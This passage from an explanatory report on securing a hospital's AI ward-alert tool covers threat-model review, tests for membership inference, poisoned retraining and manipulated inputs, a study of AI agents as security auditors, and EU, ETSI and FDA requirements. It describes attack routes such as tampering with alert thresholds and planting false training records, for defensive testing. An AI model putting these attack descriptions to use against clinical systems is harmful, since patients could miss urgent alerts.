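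The overlay is behind schedule. NIST originally aimed to publish a first draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it postponed the drafts of IR 8605 (the general volume) and IR 8605A (predictive AI) to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. Neither draft was on NIST's project page as of 20 October 2026. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

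NIST is also revising its incident-response guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part would cover cybersecurity incidents in AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse and malfunction. Staff could need both parts when a tool gives wrong scores, because they have to respond before anyone knows whether the cause was an attack. Until the drafts appear, a hospital can use the January outline as a checklist, but a vendor can't validly claim to comply with the overlay because it doesn't exist yet.

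## Checking the threat model and keeping it up to date

Even if a hospital chooses sensible defences, nobody can check its threat model unless the document connects each defence to an attack and to evidence that the defence works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends this connection, which it calls traceability, in its guidance for manufacturers, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026). A reader should be able to follow any item from the threat model to the risk assessment and then to the test records.

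### A reviewer's procedure

The reviewer should be someone who did not write the threat model. For the illustrative ward alert tool, they could work in this order:

1. Choose an asset from the system diagram, such as the alert threshold, and find every threat to it in the threat table. An asset with no threats needs a written reason.
2. For each threat, find a defence or a decision to accept the risk. An accepted risk needs a name, a reason, a review date and the assumption behind it.
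3. For each defence, find a test, its latest result and the person who has to repeat it. A defence that nobody has tested is only a plan.
4. Work backwards from the tests. If a test matches no threat, either the test is unnecessary or the table lacks a row.

The assumptions deserve the most attention because they can become false without any change at the hospital. For example, the hospital might have accepted the risk of membership inference because no outsider could query the model, but outsiders could do so if the vendor later sold an online version of the same model. FDA's example of a cautious assumption is that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or resend messages. Under that assumption, the laboratory feed needs protection even though it never leaves the building.

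### Rewriting a weak entry

Suppose the reviewer finds the entry "hacking: use encryption". It doesn't identify an attacker, a route or a harm, so nobody could test whether encryption helps. A better version would deal with one attack at a time:

| Field | Rewritten entry for the ward illustration |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A former vendor technician with a grievance, whose login still works |
| Route | Internet to the support account, then to the threshold settings |
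| Effect | The technician raises the threshold, and sick patients get no alert |
| Sign | Scores above the approved threshold without alerts |
| Defence | The vendor cancels leavers' logins the same day; the hospital closes the account between repairs and compares the threshold with the approved value every night |
| Test | Each quarter, a tester tries a cancelled login, then raises the threshold on a copy of the system. The login must fail, and the nightly comparison must report the change |
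| Owner | The hospital's head of clinical systems |

Encryption would not stop this attack, because the server lets anyone with a valid login access the settings. The rewritten entry also shows that someone who misuses the account during a genuine repair could still suppress alerts until the next comparison. If that lasted a day, stopped every true alert and affected staff who over-rely on the tool, it would cause 3 × 0.30 × 1 = 0.9 extra late recognitions. The hospital can accept that risk or compare the values every hour.

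### Tests for each kind of attack

| Test | What the tester does | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Tries to break in through logins, network connections and the support account | Routes outside the agreed scope, and attackers with more time |
| Leakage test | Runs membership inference on people known to be in or out of the training data, and tries to copy the model through queries | Stronger methods, and theft of the stored records |
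| Load test | Sends the slowest inputs that the tool accepts, then disconnects each feed in turn | Slower inputs that nobody has found |
| Manipulated-input test | Changes readings that a patient, nurse or laboratory employee could change, and records whether anyone notices | Combinations of changes that the tester did not try |
| Poisoned-retraining test | Adds false labels to a copy of the training data and checks whether the usual approval process rejects the new model | Other groups of patients, and hidden triggers |
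| Fallback drill | Announces at night that the tool is down, or that its scores are wrong | An attack that also stops the telephones and records |

FDA recommends that a penetration test report describe the testers' independence and expertise, the scope, duration and methods of the test, and the findings. A hospital that buys a tool should ask the vendor for the original report, because a summary could leave out that nobody tested the support account. FDA also recommends repeating security tests after a device is on the market, at intervals that suit the risk, such as every year.

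A leakage test needs many people who were not in the training data. Suppose a method wrongly flags 1% of them. With only 200 people, it would flag two on average, and in about 13% of tests it would flag none. The tester needs several thousand people to measure such a low rate.

In the load test, the tester should measure computing time as well as the number of requests, because a few inputs that take a long time to process can overload the server.

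The poisoned-retraining test should start with a small number of false records. In the earlier example, 51 false records instead of 200 would have been enough to stop alerts for patients with a rare combination of values. The people who approve new models should not know which one was trained on the false records, and the vendor should delete that model after the test.

A fallback drill must not put patients at risk. The hospital can keep the tool running but hide its alerts from the nurses, while a supervisor watches the alerts and tells staff about any problem they have not acted on. The supervisor's notes also show how many deteriorating patients the nurses would have recognised late.

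Even if the hospital's checks catch all 30 manipulated readings in a test, the true miss rate could still be almost 10%. An attacker would also choose the reading most likely to get through, while the tester's 30 may be typical.

### AI agents as security auditors

AI agents could do some of this testing. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, gave agents a trained medical model, patient data and written instructions, with up to 40 commands in which to write the test code, run it and save a report. The July 2026 study used six versions of the task, with three types of model for each of two datasets, one on breast cancer diagnosis and one on deaths in intensive care. The agents had to measure four things, which a formula combined into a security score out of 100:

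- how well the model keeps its accuracy when someone makes small, calculated changes to the inputs (35%)
- how well it resists membership inference (25%)
- calibration, meaning whether about 70% of the patients with a predicted risk of 70% have the predicted outcome (20%)
- how many small steps towards a patient of the opposite category it takes to change the prediction (20%)

Three AI models attempted each version three times, for a total of 54 runs.

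| AI model | Runs with full marks | Approximate cost of 18 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

Five of GPT-4o's seven failed runs ended without a report, and one produced an empty file. In the remaining run, the agent measured all four components correctly but combined them wrongly, giving a score of 34.84 instead of 56.84. With so few runs, GPT-4o's true success rate could be from 39% to 80%. The version tested dates from November 2024, so its failures are weak evidence about newer models.

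Agents got full marks for reporting figures close to the reference answers, and did not need to discover a weakness. They also did not have to decide what to test, because the instructions outlined the program for each test in pseudocode. The study did not cover poisoning or model extraction, and all the medical models were relatively simple. The marking was also loose for values near zero. For one model, the correct robustness score was 0.004, but an agent could have reported 0.104 without losing marks.

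The security score comes from an earlier paper by Eniolade that had not been peer-reviewed, and a model can score well despite serious problems. A model could score zero for calibration and full marks for everything else, and still reach 80, the level for "production" use. The membership component depends on average accuracy, so the membership test in the earlier worked example would still give the model 0.91 out of 1, even though the test can make an attacker 91% sure about a person.

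A perfect robustness score is also ambiguous, because the tests used a simpler stand-in model to choose the changes to the inputs. Eniolade acknowledges that a medical model might pass either because it resists the attack or because the changes chosen with the stand-in were ineffective.

A ward team could still use an agent to repeat routine measurements after each retraining, if a person decides what to measure and checks the results. The agent should work on an isolated copy of the tool, as in the study, with no access to the live version.

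### Joining security to patient safety

Security tests show whether an attack works, but a hospital also needs to know how it would affect patients. *AI driven pre-regulatory validation of PD-L1 analysis in lung cancer* (Makhlouf, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes a product that combines the two assessments. PD-L1 is a protein that helps doctors decide which lung cancer patients to treat with immunotherapy. The software estimates the percentage of tumour cells that carry the protein, and the important cut-offs are 1% and 50%.

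The developers treat a security hazard that could harm a patient as a safety risk under EN ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, and the EU regulation on diagnostic tests. They therefore aim to reduce it as far as possible. They also identify an easily missed target, the overlay that shows pathologists which cells the software counted as positive so that they can check the result.

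Considering safety and security together exposes a gap in one of the product's safeguards. Pathologists must closely review scores of 1–5% and 40–59.9%, because ordinary errors matter most near the cut-offs. But if an attacker changed a score from 70% to 20%, the false score would fall outside both ranges. A pathologist would still have to confirm the result, but an overlay altered to match would seem to support the false score. Makhlouf and colleagues report no security tests, so their paper illustrates the method but is not evidence that the product is secure.

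FDA recommends separate but linked safety and security assessments, partly because a control for one kind of risk can create a risk of the other kind. In the ward illustration, locking the alert screen after five wrong passwords would protect patients' names, but it would also let any visitor hide the alerts by entering wrong passwords on purpose.

### What standards and laws require

| Document | Legal force | Dates |
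|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard, unless a contract or law makes it binding | Adopted 8 December 2025; deadline for national versions 30 September 2026 |
| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | Law for high-risk AI systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Recommendations | Issued 3 February 2026 |
| Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Law for makers of "cyber devices" | Already in force |

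In the ETSI standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The vendor of the ward tool would be a "developer" and the hospital a "system operator". These are the requirements on threat modelling:

- Both must analyse threats and manage the risks.
- Their threat modelling must address any risks that arise when someone adds or changes a setting.
- The vendor must manage the risks of functions that the tool doesn't need, such as image input in a model that only has to read text.
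- The hospital must apply controls to the risks it finds, taking into account considerations such as cost and its tolerance for risk.
- The vendor must tell the hospital about threats it can't resolve, so that the hospital can include them in its own threat model. The hospital must then inform the people who use the tool.

ETSI only recommends regular reviews, so a hospital that skipped its annual review would not break a requirement. It would break one if it raised the alert threshold without considering the security risks. ETSI also recommends that threat models address AI-specific attacks, and gives poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as examples. None of these makes a tool unavailable, so a team that copied the list would have to add denial of service.

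Elsewhere in the standard, ETSI requires an inventory of assets, security testing before deployment, and tested incident and recovery plans. It recommends independent testers, a way to restore a known good state, and new security tests after major updates. Unlike NIST's draft controls, the standard is finished, so a vendor can already claim to meet it. But ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes the standard only as "positioned to support" the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions, so meeting it does not guarantee compliance with the Act.

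The law, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, but it doesn't mention threat modelling. Where appropriate, technical measures must prevent, detect and respond to poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. Developers of systems that keep learning must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The clause on attacks refers to "unauthorised third parties", so a team that worked from that clause alone could overlook misuse by an authorised user, such as a nurse with a genuine login.

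The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. According to an online copy of *Article 15*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as hiring. For systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. If the ward tool fell under Annex I, its vendor would have until August 2028 to comply.

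In the US, section 524B applies when a manufacturer seeks marketing authorisation for a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. FDA counts even a USB port as a possible connection. The manufacturer must submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities and a list of software components, provide security updates, and have processes that give reasonable assurance of security. FDA recommends a threat model but does not require one, although it can help to show that assurance. FDA recommends that the model cover the whole system, including suppliers, maintenance and disposal.

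The FDA considers it impossible to estimate the likelihood of a cyberattack from historical data, and asks manufacturers to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness instead. The yearly probabilities in the ward illustration would therefore be unsuitable for an FDA submission. A hospital can still use them to compare defences, as long as it treats them as assumptions.

FDA's rules for AI are less settled. In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the agency still planned to finalise its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their lifetime. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, FDA has been asking manufacturers many more questions about subjects such as data poisoning. This is a law firm's impression rather than a count, but a vendor would be unwise to wait for the final guidance before preparing answers.

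### When to revise the threat model

Some events should start a review immediately, whatever the date of the next scheduled one.

| Event | What to review in the ward illustration |
|---|---|
| Retraining | The source of the new labels, the share of deteriorating patients flagged in each group, and the leakage test |
| New data source | Who can change the data, and what the tool does when they stop |
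| New supplier | What the supplier can reach, including the six threats that use the support account |
| New use of the score | Attackers' motives and the harm from a false score |
| Incident | Every route the attacker used, including when the victim was the vendor or another customer |
| Marked change in attackers' capabilities | Risks that the hospital accepted because an attack needed rare skills or a lot of time |

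A new use for the tool can change the threat model even if the software stays the same. Suppose the hospital began to use the scores to decide who gets an intensive-care bed. Patients, relatives and doctors would then have a reason to raise a score, and a sicker patient could lose a bed because someone else's score was falsely high. The team would have to add these people's motives to the attacker profiles and give false alarms a higher impact rating.

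In the US, manufacturers may be able to retrain a medical device's model without submitting a new application to the FDA. Their application for the device can include a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a change consistent with the plan doesn't need a further application if the device remains safe and effective. The vendor still has to check each new model for poisoning, because the plan covers the retraining method and can't guarantee that new training records are genuine.

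Attackers' capabilities are the hardest item to monitor because nobody notifies the hospital when they change. FDA warns that a weakness a penetration tester can exploit is likely to become easier for attackers to exploit over a device's lifetime. The two successful agents in the auditor study turned written outlines into working test code for less than a dollar a run, and an attacker with the model and suitable data could use the same ability. If the ward team accepted a risk because few people could write the code, it should reconsider.
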